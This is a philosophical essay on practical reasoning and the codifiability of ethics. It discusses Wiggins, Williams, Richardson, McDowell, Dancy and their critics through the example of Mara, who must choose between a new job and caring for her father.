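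Oddly, if the only aim is to be in London by 4.15, the theory also counts catching the 2.30 and throwing one's luggage out of the window as satisfactory, because that plan also guarantees arriving on time. We reject it because we want our luggage. Nobody would think of mentioning most of the aims that make a plan sensible.

Peter Geach replied in the same year, and mostly agreed. He recalled a letter to a political weekly about somebody he calls Colonel Bogey. The letter-writer accepted the Colonel's premises and his logic but rejected his conclusion, because a vital premise was missing, namely the existence of Communist China. Geach points out that this would be a silly reply to a deduction, but might be a fair one to an argument about what to do. An opponent can produce a further aim that the Colonel has to accept, and the Colonel's conclusion may be inconsistent with his old aims and the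 new one taken together. (China's existence is a fact, but presumably the Colonel also had to accept the aim of not going to war with it.)

On Geach's account, defeat comes from aims that the reasoner left out. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Kenny rejected the apparent implication that a reasoner who left nothing out would be safe. He thought it a fantasy to look for a premise so complete that nothing could defeat it and yet specific enough to yield a decision. "Be in London by 4.15" is specific enough to help someone choose a train, but it is easier to defeat than "live well", which is too general to settle the choice.

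Neither example rules out a premise that does both jobs, because one could try a very long premise that lists every aim the man has. But he may not have all his aims yet, and the longer the list gets, the less likely it is that any train will satisfy all of it. If the only uncrowded train gets in at 5.00, no plan is satisfactory, and Kenny's logic, as described so far, gives no further guidance. The man has to decide whether being on time matters more than working, so the list would also need to include how much each aim matters.

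### Concerns without a common measure

Wiggins denies that an agent's concerns form a "closed, complete, consistent system". He thinks our concerns by their nature make claims on us that can't all be met, and he takes this as a sign that there are many good things, not that we are irrational. The weight of a concern need not be settled in advance, and our concerns need not form a hierarchy. When they do have some order, thinking about a new situation can upset that order and change a person's idea of what they are living for.

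The opposing view is that deliberation is calculation. Chappell traces it back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, and explains that on such theories there are truths about what to do, but finding them takes only the relevant information and some arithmetic, not wisdom. For example, if time with her father and designing bridges were both good only as sources of pleasure, Mara could add up the pleasure on each side.

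In his companion essay on weakness of will, Wiggins notes that Aristotle called the idea of universal commensurability absurd and denied that knowledge and money have a common measure. But Aristotle also thought that a person who has to act can always ask which action would be better from the point of view of *eudaimonia*, or living well. So people can compare goods that have no common measure. Williams agrees that an agent can consider which of two conflicting things matters more to her without supposing that they supply different amounts of a single commodity.

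The lack of a common measure is therefore less of a problem for the list than it seems. A dictionary orders words without measuring them, and Mara's list could likewise always rank her father first, then promises, then work, then money. Such a list would be finite, available beforehand and sufficient. Living by it would be terrible, because she would have to give up designing bridges permanently if that saved her father a minute's walk. But that is an objection to this particular ranking, and someone might devise a more sensible one.

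Wiggins's more important claim is that the weights are not fixed. Suppose Mara has 20 concerns. If each had a fixed weight, 20 numbers and a rule for adding them would cover every conflict. If the weight of each depended on which others were at stake, it might take a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20) possible combinations. That number is finite, but Wiggins thinks the details of the situation matter too, and nobody can count those.

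Wiggins supports this mainly by describing how deliberation seems to go, and he says only that the weights *need* not be fixed. Some people probably have a settled order of priorities and keep to it for years. His description fits Mara, who before Wednesday had never had to compare her work with her father's mornings. But it leaves open whether there was a fact on Tuesday about how she would, or should, compare them.

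He also says that Aristotle's claim that the best life lacks nothing may mean only that it lacks nothing a person who had chosen to live well would think worth bothering with. On this reading, the best life need not include everything anyone would value. This suggests a way to shorten the list, since someone with a clear idea of the life she wants can ignore a great deal. But she would first need that clear idea, which is the specification Wiggins thinks deliberation has to find.

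Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that virtues may conflict and still have a common end. He proposes that they serve a single highest end, but denies that it would work as a universal rule, because circumstances could always affect how a person achieved it or prevent her from achieving it. If he is right, Mara could have only one ultimate end and still be unable to deduce from it what to do on Friday.

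### Seeing what matters

Wiggins thinks that an agent often notices a particular fact first, and that this brings to mind the general concern that makes it important. Textbooks put the two in the opposite order when they set out a practical syllogism. But we have to notice for ourselves which of our concerns a situation affects. On Thursday evening, Mara goes back to the office for her umbrella and finds the apprentice still there, getting his practice papers wrong. She sees that he is going to need her next spring, and only then thinks about how much her promise matters.

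Wiggins calls the ability to see this "situational appreciation", following Aristotle's remarks about a kind of perception in practical matters. McDowell also starts from this ability, and considers identifying virtue with a reliable sensitivity of this kind. A wise person brings to a situation as many of the relevant concerns as its importance deserves. The general premise she ends up with may have any number of exceptions. It only has to be good enough for the case in front of her, meaning that nothing in that case defeats it. Wiggins thinks there is no formal test for whether a premise is good enough, or for which of two competing syllogisms is better.

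The example of the apprentice shows that Mara needs some way of finding the right entry on her list. It doesn't show that the list was incomplete, because the promise could have been on it all along, among many other entries, and she might have looked it up only when she saw the practice papers. Anyone who wanted the list to settle what she should do would also have to write down how to find the right entry.

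"Situational appreciation" may not explain how Mara finds it. Saying that she has more situational appreciation than a colleague doesn't tell us much about why she noticed that the apprentice was in trouble when the colleague had just walked past him. This is like saying that a chess master finds good moves because she has an eye for a position.

The ability to see what matters in a chess position can have an explanation, however. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that a chess master could remember positions from real games far better than weaker players could, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. This suggests that part of what looks like insight is a large stock of familiar patterns. Something similar may be true of Mara, who has trained apprentices before. If so, her ability to see what matters would depend on patterns that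 another person could perhaps describe, although the description would probably be very long.

Wiggins did not claim to have explained the ability. He presented his account as a framework for describing how people's concerns and their view of the facts affect each other, and warned that it would neither predict what people will do nor prescribe what they should do. He suspected that philosophers who wanted more than this were hoping for a system of rules that would save them some of the pain of thinking and feeling. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible. The notion of situational appreciation identifies what a list of premises would have to replace, but we need some other reason to believe that no list could replace it.

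### Williams's motivational set

Williams approaches the question from the agent's motives, which he collectively calls her "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes not only desires but also ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotion, personal loyalties and projects. As an internalist, he ties all of a person's reasons to her S.

On the simplest version of this view, Mara has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of her desires. Williams thinks this is too simple even before anyone deliberates. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though the man thinks he has one. His desire to drink what is in the bottle gives him no reason, because it depends on a false belief. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that belief, but drinking petrol won't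 satisfy it.

If the man drinks the petrol, his desire and his false belief explain why, just as they would have if the bottle had contained gin. But the fact that the bottle contains petrol is not in his S, so even a perfect list of his attitudes would not show what he has reason to do.

Williams then describes what deliberation can do. A person can find an order in which to satisfy several desires, as Mara would if she asked the new firm to wait until after the apprentice's exams. A person can also decide which of two conflicting desires matters more. Finally, a person can specify an end, as in Wiggins, by looking for what Williams calls a constitutive solution. For example, someone who knows only that they want to be entertained can decide what would make for an entertaining evening.

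Deliberation can also remove things from S. Sometimes it shows that a desire rests on a false belief, and a list could include a rule for that. It is much harder to write a rule for the effects of imagination, which is Williams's more interesting case. Someone may want a thing because she hasn't pictured clearly enough what it would be like, and lose the desire once she does. Imagination can also create new desires. Mara has always known that designing bridges means sitting at a screen for most of the day, but when she spends an hour really imagining it, she may find that she wants it less, or that she can't wait to start.

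Williams concludes that we shouldn't think of S as "statically given". He also considers the objection that if imagination counts as deliberation, nobody can say what an agent might end up with a reason to do. He accepts this and thinks a theory of practical reasoning ought to preserve the unclarity. He writes that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". In his view, it is indeterminate which ways of changing one's mind count as rational deliberation. Mara could have a definite set of motives on Tuesday, and there might still be no definite answer to which actions she could reach from them by reasoning.

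This may be the clearest argument in either author that a list of an agent's present motives would be insufficient, but Williams can't push it very far. His main aim is to show that nobody has reasons that are independent of their motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams says the family's claim is false if it means that Owen's motives give him a reason to join. If it means anything else, Williams thinks it is at best unclear, because Owen has no motive from which he could reason his way to wanting to enlist. This argument would fail if the imagination could take anyone from any motives to any others, because Owen could then come to want to enlist. Williams therefore needs many cases in which it is clear which motives an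 agent could not reach, and in those cases a list of the agent's present motives might be enough.

It is also hard to know when one has such a case. Williams discusses a man who needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in his own health. Williams thinks we may still say that the man has a reason to take the medicine, because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. We would have to say that he has no such reason only if we gave up that suspicion, and Williams thinks we seldom know enough to do so. Mara's sister would have the same difficulty knowing whether her list of Mara's motives was complete.

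### Whether Mara finds her end or makes it

Suppose that by Friday Mara has decided that a good working life, for her, means training young engineers. She might have discovered that she wanted this all along, or her wish might have been too vague to contain an answer, and she supplied one. The difference matters because a well-informed person could have put a hidden want on the list on Tuesday, but could not have included a want that did not exist yet.

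Fehige offers a test that favours discovery. Roughly, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased if she fully represented it to herself. She need not be thinking about it now, just as a father mending a tap still cares about his children. By this test, if a full and vivid thought of training engineers would have pleased Mara on Tuesday, she already wanted to do it then.

Fehige recognises that the test needs refining. Somebody might be in too bad a mood for any thought to please her, or so used to her comfortable flat that the thought of it gives her no pleasure. He suggests asking how she would feel in a cool hour, and whether she would be happier thinking of the thing or of its opposite. He adds that philosophers can adjust the details to get the notion of desire that their theory of rationality needs.

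That is reasonable for a definition, but it makes it hard to say what Mara wanted all along. Picturing the training first might make bridge design seem lonely, while picturing the bridges first might make training seem dull. Both thoughts could be full and vivid, and she could have them in a cool hour. To say which job she really wanted on Tuesday, someone would have to choose the order in which she imagines them. We don't know how common such cases are, and Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment doesn't help, because its results fit either discovery or invention.

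On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle holds that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than the other way round, and that finding the right specification of one's end is partly an intellectual problem, which a self-indulgent person gets wrong. On this view, Mara might have discovered that passing engineering on is the best part of it, and her wants may have changed to fit. A wise friend could have known this on Tuesday, when Mara did not yet want to train anybody. So the more Wiggins treats specification as something people can get right, the more he allows that someone wiser than Mara could write a correct list of what she should aim at. He could reply that what is right for her depends on circumstances nobody could foresee, but then those circumstances, rather than specification itself, would prevent anyone from writing the list in advance.

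It would be surprising if every case were alike. The wish for an interesting holiday excludes two weeks in the office, but it is hard to believe that it always secretly picks out the Pyrenees over a week of opera. Such cases are less of a threat to fixed premises than they may seem, because a list could truthfully say that either holiday would do. The difficulty comes afterwards. If Mara chooses the opera and comes to love it, she has a reason to buy a ticket next winter that she would not have had if she had gone walking, and Tuesday's list couldn't include it. An author could try to write down both futures, but would then have to do the same for every open choice that she makes. (Here Mara acquires the new concern partly by experience, and people may come to value things in that way that they could not have imagined beforehand.)

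### Richardson's standards

The American philosopher Henry Richardson considers what distinguishes specifying an end well from specifying it badly in his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). Drawing on Aristotle and Kant, he argues that individuals can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, including ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake. Ultimate ends are the hardest cases for anyone who thinks that reasoning about an end must mean asking what it is good for.

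Richardson gave his fullest account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). In an earlier article on moral norms, he had explained what makes one norm a specification of another. The new norm must add detail relevant to the original, such as when, where, how or for whom to do something, and whatever fully satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original.

The last condition is stricter than it sounds. "See my father every weekday morning" counts as a specification of "see my father at least once a month". But "design bridges" is not a specification of "have a good working life", because Mara could design bridges for a firm that made her miserable. She would need something more like "design bridges, with decent colleagues and enough time to do it properly", and even that may have exceptions. The condition also rules out a common form of cheating, which is to claim to have specified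 an end after really abandoning it. If Mara decided that looking at her father's photograph could count as seeing him once a month, she would not be specifying that end.

Many specifications will meet these conditions, so Richardson also needs a standard for choosing between them. He proposes coherence, meaning roughly that a specification is better if it makes the agent's ends fit together and support one another. He doesn't think this requires a common measure of value. Suppose Mara could specify her working life either as designing bridges in the new city or as training engineers where she lives now. The second fits well with her promise to the apprentice and lets her be with her father in the mornings. It also gives her a new reason to care about the apprentice's exams, since helping him would be part of her work as well as something she promised.

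One worry is that coherence can be too easy to achieve. Mara could also make her ends fit together by deciding she never cared much about engineering, and a person with few ends and low hopes may be very coherent. Richardson can answer that a specification has to preserve the end it specifies, but people sometimes ought to give up an end, and the requirement of coherence doesn't determine which one.

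Richardson's proposal also challenges the case against fixed premises, which depends on some changes of ends following no rule. If standards of coherence always picked out one best specification, they would be a rule for changing ends, and Tuesday's list could include them along with Mara's vague ends. Richardson does not claim that they do, and he leaves a good deal to the agent's judgement. Mara may well find two equally coherent specifications that satisfy his conditions. She might stay and train engineers, or she might take the bridge job, move her father in with her brother and come back each month to help the apprentice. By Richardson's standards, either choice would be reasonable, and after making it she would assess her other ends by how well they fit with it.

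## Whether a finite code could capture practical judgement, 1979–2025

Richardson leaves a good deal to Mara's judgement. In "Virtue and Reason", John McDowell says he thinks that no set of universal principles captures a reasonably adult view of how to live, a claim philosophers call uncodifiability. However subtle the rules were, in some cases applying them mechanically would seem wrong to the very person who had drawn them up. McDowell therefore rejects a reply that a critic might make to Richardson, that people who judge well must be following rules, even if they can't state them, and that somebody with enough patience could write those rules down and add them to Mara's list.

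McDowell holds that nobody could fully write out a person's view of how to live, even if that view stayed the same. In a note, he distinguishes this from the claim that people change their minds, and suggests that Wiggins sometimes conflates the two. He admits that the distinction is not sharp, because it can be hard to tell whether someone has discovered what her view requires or has modified it.

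McDowell gives little direct argument for uncodifiability. He cites Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and he thinks uncodifiability should seem obvious to anyone without the prejudice that a person can act consistently only if she is following a principle that someone could state. He spends most of his effort arguing against that prejudice.

### Adding two

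His argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, thinking he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 also fits the rule "add 2 as far as 1000, then add 4", so it could not have shown that he had a mechanism in his mind that would keep producing the right numbers, which is a natural way to picture understanding "add 2". Asking him would not have helped, because he would have said he was adding 2 each time.

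McDowell doesn't think teachers should worry about this. They are right to expect 1002, but he thinks a hidden mechanism adds nothing to their grounds. People can rely on one another to go on in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who includes in this shared background our sense of humour and of what counts as a rebuke.

If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, a moral judgement is not irrational just because it depends on them too. Suppose two people disagree about whether a joke was cruel, and one of them runs out of arguments and says, "Don't you see?" McDowell thinks she can be right without relying on any formula. According to the prejudice he rejects, either she is relying on a formula that she hasn't managed to state, or there is nothing to see and she is merely deciding what to call the joke.

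This is a good answer to somebody who insists there must be a formula, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. "Add 2" is a formula, and McDowell accepts that it explains why a pupil who has reached 1000 writes 1002. If the only problem with Mara's list were that its readers had to understand words in the usual way, the list would be as good as a rule of arithmetic. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever make a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that Kant's followers would have nothing to worry about if his moral law turned out to have the same standing as a basic rule of logic.

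### One concern rather than another

McDowell also describes what guides people if a code does not. A person who misses a party to comfort a friend knows that the party would be fun and that the friend is in trouble. She acts on her concern for her friend because the friend's trouble strikes her as the salient fact. On McDowell's account, if she is virtuous, the friend's trouble silences the attraction of the party, which means that for the moment she sees the fun as no reason to go, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. Somebody who feels the pull of the party and resists it shows self-control, which McDowell, like Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue.

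Simply ranking friends above parties doesn't seem to capture her judgement. If the friend is upset about a football match and the party is her grandmother's ninetieth birthday, she should probably go to the party. She could amend the ranking so that serious troubles come before ordinary parties, but then she has to decide which troubles are serious, and the amended ranking gives the right answer only because she already knows what it should be.

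Nobody could write the codes for kindness, fairness and the other virtues independently of each other. A kind person cares about other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is somebody else's right to something, and sparing the first person's feelings would be wrong. McDowell infers that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. The code for kindness would therefore have to include the code for fairness, and eventually the codes for all the other virtues.

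In 2012 Wiggins presented the difficulty as a dilemma, which Clarke (2016), in *Wiggins on Practical Knowledge*, sets out. Suppose that somebody tries to explain a whole outlook in rules of the form

In circumstances C, it is always right to do A.

Wiggins thinks that any such rule will be open to outrageous counterexamples, however long the description of C. Whoever writes the rule can protect it by adding "other things being equal". But only someone who already shares the outlook can tell when other things are equal, so the rule no longer explains the outlook to anyone else.

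Wiggins applies the same reasoning to skills. The retiring head of a family firm can give her successor plenty of advice, but she can't write a manual that covers everything she would have known how to handle. Clarke objects that skills are different. Knowing how to ride a bicycle might consist in knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. That knowledge can be true even if moving that way doesn't work on ice, whereas a rule about what is always right is false if it fails once. Clarke may well be right about bicycles, but his objection doesn't affect what Wiggins says about rules of conduct.

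The dilemma is a better argument for uncodifiability than any argument about the number series, because it does not apply equally to "add 2". But Wiggins can only predict that the counterexamples will never run out. Short moral rules have obvious exceptions, but this does not prove that every long rule has them too.

### Loar's constraints on belief and desire

Rationality can be codified at least in part, since logic textbooks already contain some of it. Brian Loar tried to codify a part of it in *Mind and Meaning* (1981). To explain what makes a physical state a belief or a desire, he listed constraints on how these states fit together. For example, a person who believes something does not also believe its negation, and a person who wants an outcome tends to do what she believes will produce it, unless she has competing desires. On his account, if states of a person's brain exclude and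 produce one another in the pattern the constraints describe, those states are her beliefs and desires. The constraints describe a form that everybody's attitudes are supposed to take, but they leave open which beliefs and desires a particular person has.

McDowell replied in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, a supplement to the entry that Steven Yalowitz revised in 2025, explains that McDowell had a much broader conception of rationality. It covers wanting what is good as well as reasoning correctly, and it includes general principles such as acting on all the available considerations. McDowell thought we can discover mistakes in our conception of rationality, much as we can discover mistakes in our beliefs about the world.

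Suppose the apprentice tells Mara that he no longer needs her help, and she stays for his sake anyway. Her sister can't make sense of this, because he has released Mara from the promise. Later the sister comes to think, for the first time, that loyalty can be a good reason even when nobody has a claim on it. She understands Mara only because she has corrected her own idea of what is reasonable to do. McDowell thinks that nobody could anticipate all such corrections, and therefore that no permanent set of principles could capture rationality.

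Yalowitz answers that there is usually a simpler explanation. The sister may just find out that the apprentice was lying to save Mara trouble, and then she can understand Mara by the standards she already had. He also points out that McDowell's claim that our grasp of rationality can change neither implies nor follows from the claim that its principles have exceptions.

Even if the sister did correct her standards, this would show only that people can't be sure their list of principles is final. Like the beliefs in Quine's argument, principles can all be open to revision and still be listed.

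Part of rationality may be codifiable in any case, and Engel (2002), in *La rationalité est-elle incodifiable ?*, argues that at least a strong core of it must be. Loar's simplest constraints are plausible candidates, because an interpreter could make little sense of someone who constantly believed things and their negations. These constraints rule out Mara's believing both that the train takes three hours and that it doesn't, but they don't determine how she should choose between bridges and her father.

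### Laws that mention changing ends

William Child argued in 1993 that people have no fixed ends from which complete generalisations could start. People do not all have the same aims, and a person's aims change over her life. The same is true of the values that guide what we believe. Scientists choosing between theories care about simplicity, scope and consistency, but they have no fixed formula for deciding which to maximise. Child concluded that the generalisations we use to understand one another are rules of thumb. Applying them takes a great deal of detail about the situation, which he thought a universal law could not include. He offered this as support, not as proof, for Davidson's view that there are no strict laws about the mind.

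Yalowitz objects that the same reasoning would rule out laws about matches. A law that guaranteed that a match would light when struck would have to mention that it was dry, that there was enough oxygen, and much else. The law would be long, but nobody infers that it couldn't exist. If people's ends vary, laws can mention those too. Let M1 be Mara's believing that the new firm would have her designing bridges, and M2 her believing that her present firm would let her train engineers. Two of the laws might then be

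(M1 and M2 and E1) → she accepts the job
(M1 and M2 and E2) → she turns it down

where E1 is her aiming above all to design bridges and E2 is her aiming above all to train engineers. Real laws would have many more conditions, but Yalowitz thinks that Child has not explained why anybody would have to leave some of them out.

Yalowitz's objection to Child's argument about laws is fair, but it is less help to someone listing Mara's premises. Even if both laws always held, someone writing the list on Tuesday would still have to know which end Mara will have on Friday. For that they would need another law about how her ends change. Child hasn't shown that there is no such law, and Yalowitz's objection doesn't require one.

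Yalowitz thinks competition between rational requirements may better explain why principles have exceptions. Mara doesn't have time to check all her reasoning, gather all the evidence about both firms and consider everything that might matter to her by Friday afternoon, so she has to do some of these things badly. If the requirements have no order of importance, each can only be a principle with exceptions. Some philosophers add that breaking one can even be sensible. Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that acting against one's considered judgement is sometimes more rational than following it, since the judgement may be wrong.

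A code may still be possible without a ranking. If neither requirement has priority, the code can correctly state that either will do, as a list could about the two holidays. Cases are harder when one requirement clearly matters more on a particular occasion but not in general.

### What people ought to do and what they will do

McDowell claimed that no finite set of principles determines what a person ought to do, and moved quickly from there to the claim that no finite set of laws determines what she will do. Yalowitz objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. People are sometimes irrational and always have limited time and memory, so what they do can depart from what they should do.

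Mara might have a colleague who says yes to every request. Anyone who knows this can predict his answers, although it may be very hard to state when he ought to refuse. His behaviour would be codifiable even if good judgement about favours were not.

Davidson would deny that this could happen everywhere, because he thought an interpreter can find attitudes only in somebody who is mostly rational, but that still leaves room for many exceptions. Uncodifiability is therefore mainly a problem for the friend who wants to tell Mara what she should do, and for anyone building an agent meant to act well. Mara's sister, who only wants to predict, may have other problems, but McDowell's argument doesn't show that her list must fail.

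### Dancy's holism of reasons

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. Generalists think it does. Dancy's main argument relies on the holism of reasons, according to which the illness of Mara's father can count against taking the job in one case and for it in another.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if someone knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the thing's looking red is a reason for her to believe that it is blue. Dancy holds that she then has no reason at all to believe that it is red, not even a weaker one that is outweighed.

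Dancy thinks reasons for action work in the same way. Illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour of the act if one wants to protest against a law that interferes in people's private lives. It is normally considerate to wipe the sweat from somebody's forehead, but if he is sweating because he has been torturing a prisoner, Dancy thinks his discomfort gives us no reason to help him.

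Dancy is criticising an earlier philosopher, W. D. Ross, who had already given up the search for principles that settle every case. In 1930 Ross proposed a short list of considerations, such as having made a promise or owing somebody gratitude, that always count but can be outweighed by others. Ross thought we must use judgement to decide how they add up. Dancy objects that even a consideration on this list might count for nothing, or count the other way. He asks, for example, what someone should do if she has promised not to keep her next three promises.

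Holism about reasons comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Garrett Cullity defends a weak particularism on which some considerations count differently from case to case while others always count the same way. He notes that its defenders can't argue for it by claiming that all reasons are variable. Dancy can accept that a few reasons happen never to vary, but he denies that morality needs a stock of them.

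### A fixed rule for variable reasons

McKeever and Ridge argued in 2005 that holism, even if true, leaves codifiability open. Consider the rule:

Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in another's pain.

If an apprentice tells a joke and everyone in the office enjoys it, their pleasure counts in favour of his telling it, unless the joke is about a colleague's stammer and they enjoy seeing her suffer. So pleasure is a reason in one case and not in the other, as holism allows. But the same finite rule covers both cases: pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. Anybody could have written that rule down before hearing either joke.

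The example of Mara's father is just as easy to codify. Whichever city he lives in, his illness is a reason for her to live near him. Even Kant may have been a holist in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading on which he thought somebody's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

Dancy replies to generalists who defend their principles by adding conditions. A promise may be a reason to act only if the person made it freely and did not promise anything immoral. But he thinks her having made it freely is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. Adding enough conditions guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among them, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee.

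The distinction between reasons and the conditions that enable them is probably sound, but it doesn't affect whether a code is possible. A recipe can include heating the oven as well as buying flour, although heat is not an ingredient. Similarly, Mara's list could include her reasons and their enabling conditions under separate headings.

Dancy has also argued that if reasons can vary with context, it would be a "cosmic accident" if they happened to follow a finite set of principles. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same property as being pleasure that is not malicious, the rule about pleasure would be no accident. Their reply only requires this theory of goodness to be consistent with holism, not to be true. Holism by itself then gives us no reason to think that a code is unlikely, and a code could exist even if only by accident.

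Particularists could instead claim that no finite formula captures how reasons combine. In the simplest formula, each reason has a weight, and an act is right if the total is positive. Suppose Mara's wish to design bridges counts 5 in favour of the job and her father's illness counts 4 against it. The total is 1, so she should go. Her promise to the apprentice counts 2 against, which brings the total to −1, so she should stay. Many particularists deny that reasons combine by addition or by any other formula we could write down.

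Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists cannot explain what a reason is if they deny that there is a formula for combining reasons into a verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists usually say that a reason for an act is something that counts in its favour. The meaning of that is fairly clear if there is a formula, because adding a positive number raises the total, but Berker thinks that without a formula "counts in favour" is only a metaphor. Particularists could answer that a judge may recognise what supports a verdict without being able to calculate the verdict from it, but they would still have to explain what she is recognising.

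Even without a formula, there could be a code, because a long enough table could give a verdict for every combination of a finite number of considerations, as with Mara's 20 concerns. Particularists therefore also need the number of relevant considerations, or of relevant differences of degree, to be unlimited.

### Learning from finitely many cases

Generalists argue that some pattern must exist. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start from how ordinary facts change our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she broke it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we change our minds again. At each stage, a fact that we can describe without moral words leads us to a new verdict.

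Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People learn to use a word like "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply it correctly to new cases.
3. They could do so only if they had grasped a pattern in the examples, which continues in the new cases.
4. So wrong acts must have something in common that one can describe without using moral words.

Particularists who think moral concepts are "shapeless" deny the conclusion. As *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) explains, they hold that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies need not have any natural features in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that a word has to apply to things because of how they are. If two acts were exactly alike in every other way, one could not be wrong and the other right.

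Most particularists accept that last point, but it gives the generalist little support. It implies that a complete description of an act and its circumstances would settle whether the act was wrong, so one could in principle list every possible complete description with its verdict. Both sides agree that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would consist mostly of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. If there were endlessly many possible circumstances, the list would be infinite, so it would not be a closed list for Mara either.

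Particularists have several answers to the argument about learning. McDowell had already considered how a pupil can go on to new cases after very little teaching. If the pupil works out a universal formula from a handful of examples, we still have to explain how he hit on the right one, which is at least as hard. McDowell prefers to say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices. Cruel acts have their cruelty in common, but someone with no interest in other people's suffering might be unable to see it.

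Dancy compares moral knowledge with knowing the word "and". The word joins two statements in "It rained and we stayed in", but does something different in "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers know a range of things the word can do, and recognise new ones, without comparing them all to a central use. He thinks an experienced judge knows in the same way what sort of difference cruelty can make. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006), Smith notes that Dancy even finds a use for principles, as reminders of the kind of importance a feature can have.

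The comparison with language is risky for particularists, though. Fluent speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to say why, yet grammar has rules. Mara's inability to state a rule for cruelty is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one.

A better answer is to question how well people apply moral words to new cases. McKeever and Ridge make the related argument that a wise person could judge reliably in a full range of new situations only if the possible reasons, and the conditions that affect them, were finite in number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that this exaggerates what wise people can do. Wise people may judge well in most new situations but fail in utterly unfamiliar ones. If so, they need only have grasped a pattern that holds across the cases they are likely to meet.

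Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that any one person's judgements follow some finite pattern. She has a finite brain, and a sufficiently long description could capture how it responds to the facts of a case. But that description would include her mistakes, such as those she makes when tired or because of prejudices she has never noticed, so it would describe which acts she would call wrong rather than which acts are wrong. To turn it into a code of conduct, someone would need a standard for recognising the mistakes and would have to remove them. The description would also be about neurons, and might not divide into beliefs, desires and values that anyone could list.

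Generalists could try to close this gap by equating what is wrong with what people would agree to call wrong after enough reflection. Those people also have finite brains, so a finite description might cover them. But this theory of right and wrong is controversial, and the argument about learning does not establish it.

### What an author could write beforehand

Particularists can accept that there are true moral principles and still deny that anyone could list them all. Richard Holton proposed in 2002 that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains every moral truth. On his account, principles contain a hidden "that's it" clause. "Lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts of the case, no other principle supersedes this one.

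The clause serves the same purpose as the line "and nothing else matters to this decision", which Mara may be able to add truthfully on Friday but not on Tuesday.

Aristotle described the same difficulty for lawmakers, in a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that McDowell cites. A law has to be general, and on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. When an exception arises, Aristotle thinks a judge should correct the law as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compares this with the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. His advice assumes that the lawmaker could have put the exception into words if he had known about it. A rule might therefore be able to cover each exception, but the lawmaker would have had to think of all of them before any had happened.

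This suggests a more modest form of uncodifiability than McDowell's: nobody can write a finite code in advance that gives the right answer in every case without relying on a reader who already knows what matters. This claim could be true even if reasons follow a pattern, and even if there is a complete finite code that nobody will ever discover. It requires only that people writing a code don't know enough about what will happen, or about what will matter when it does. The rule about pleasure is not a counterexample, because it settles only one question about one kind of reason. The argument about learning doesn't refute this claim either, because people can learn a pattern they can't write down.

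The modest claim rests on two observations rather than a proof. People who draft codes of conduct keep having to amend them or leave room for discretion, and moral philosophers have not produced a code that most of their colleagues accept. This is good evidence that no existing code is complete, and fairly good evidence that the next one won't be. It is much weaker evidence for McDowell's claim that codes fall short because of the nature of the subject, not because of how much their writers know.

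The claim is also much more plausible for some questions than for others. A car park can publish nearly complete rules about where to park. Mara could decide in advance to refuse any job that pays less than half her present salary, and this rule might serve her well all her life. But every attempt to codify how to live, or what would be best all things considered, seems to fail, because almost anything could bear on the answer.

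People may not need a complete code to rely on one another. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) contrasts two agents. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, while Patty is predictable because she reliably judges what matters in each case. Dancy thinks we can depend on Patty, just as we depend on most people to act sensibly without first agreeing on the principles of good sense. That is reasonable if we have known Patty for years. It is harder with a stranger, who can always find some difference between her own case and everybody else's, and we may not be able to tell whether she has noticed a real exception or is making excuses. A written rule gives other people something to hold her to, even if the rule is sometimes wrong.

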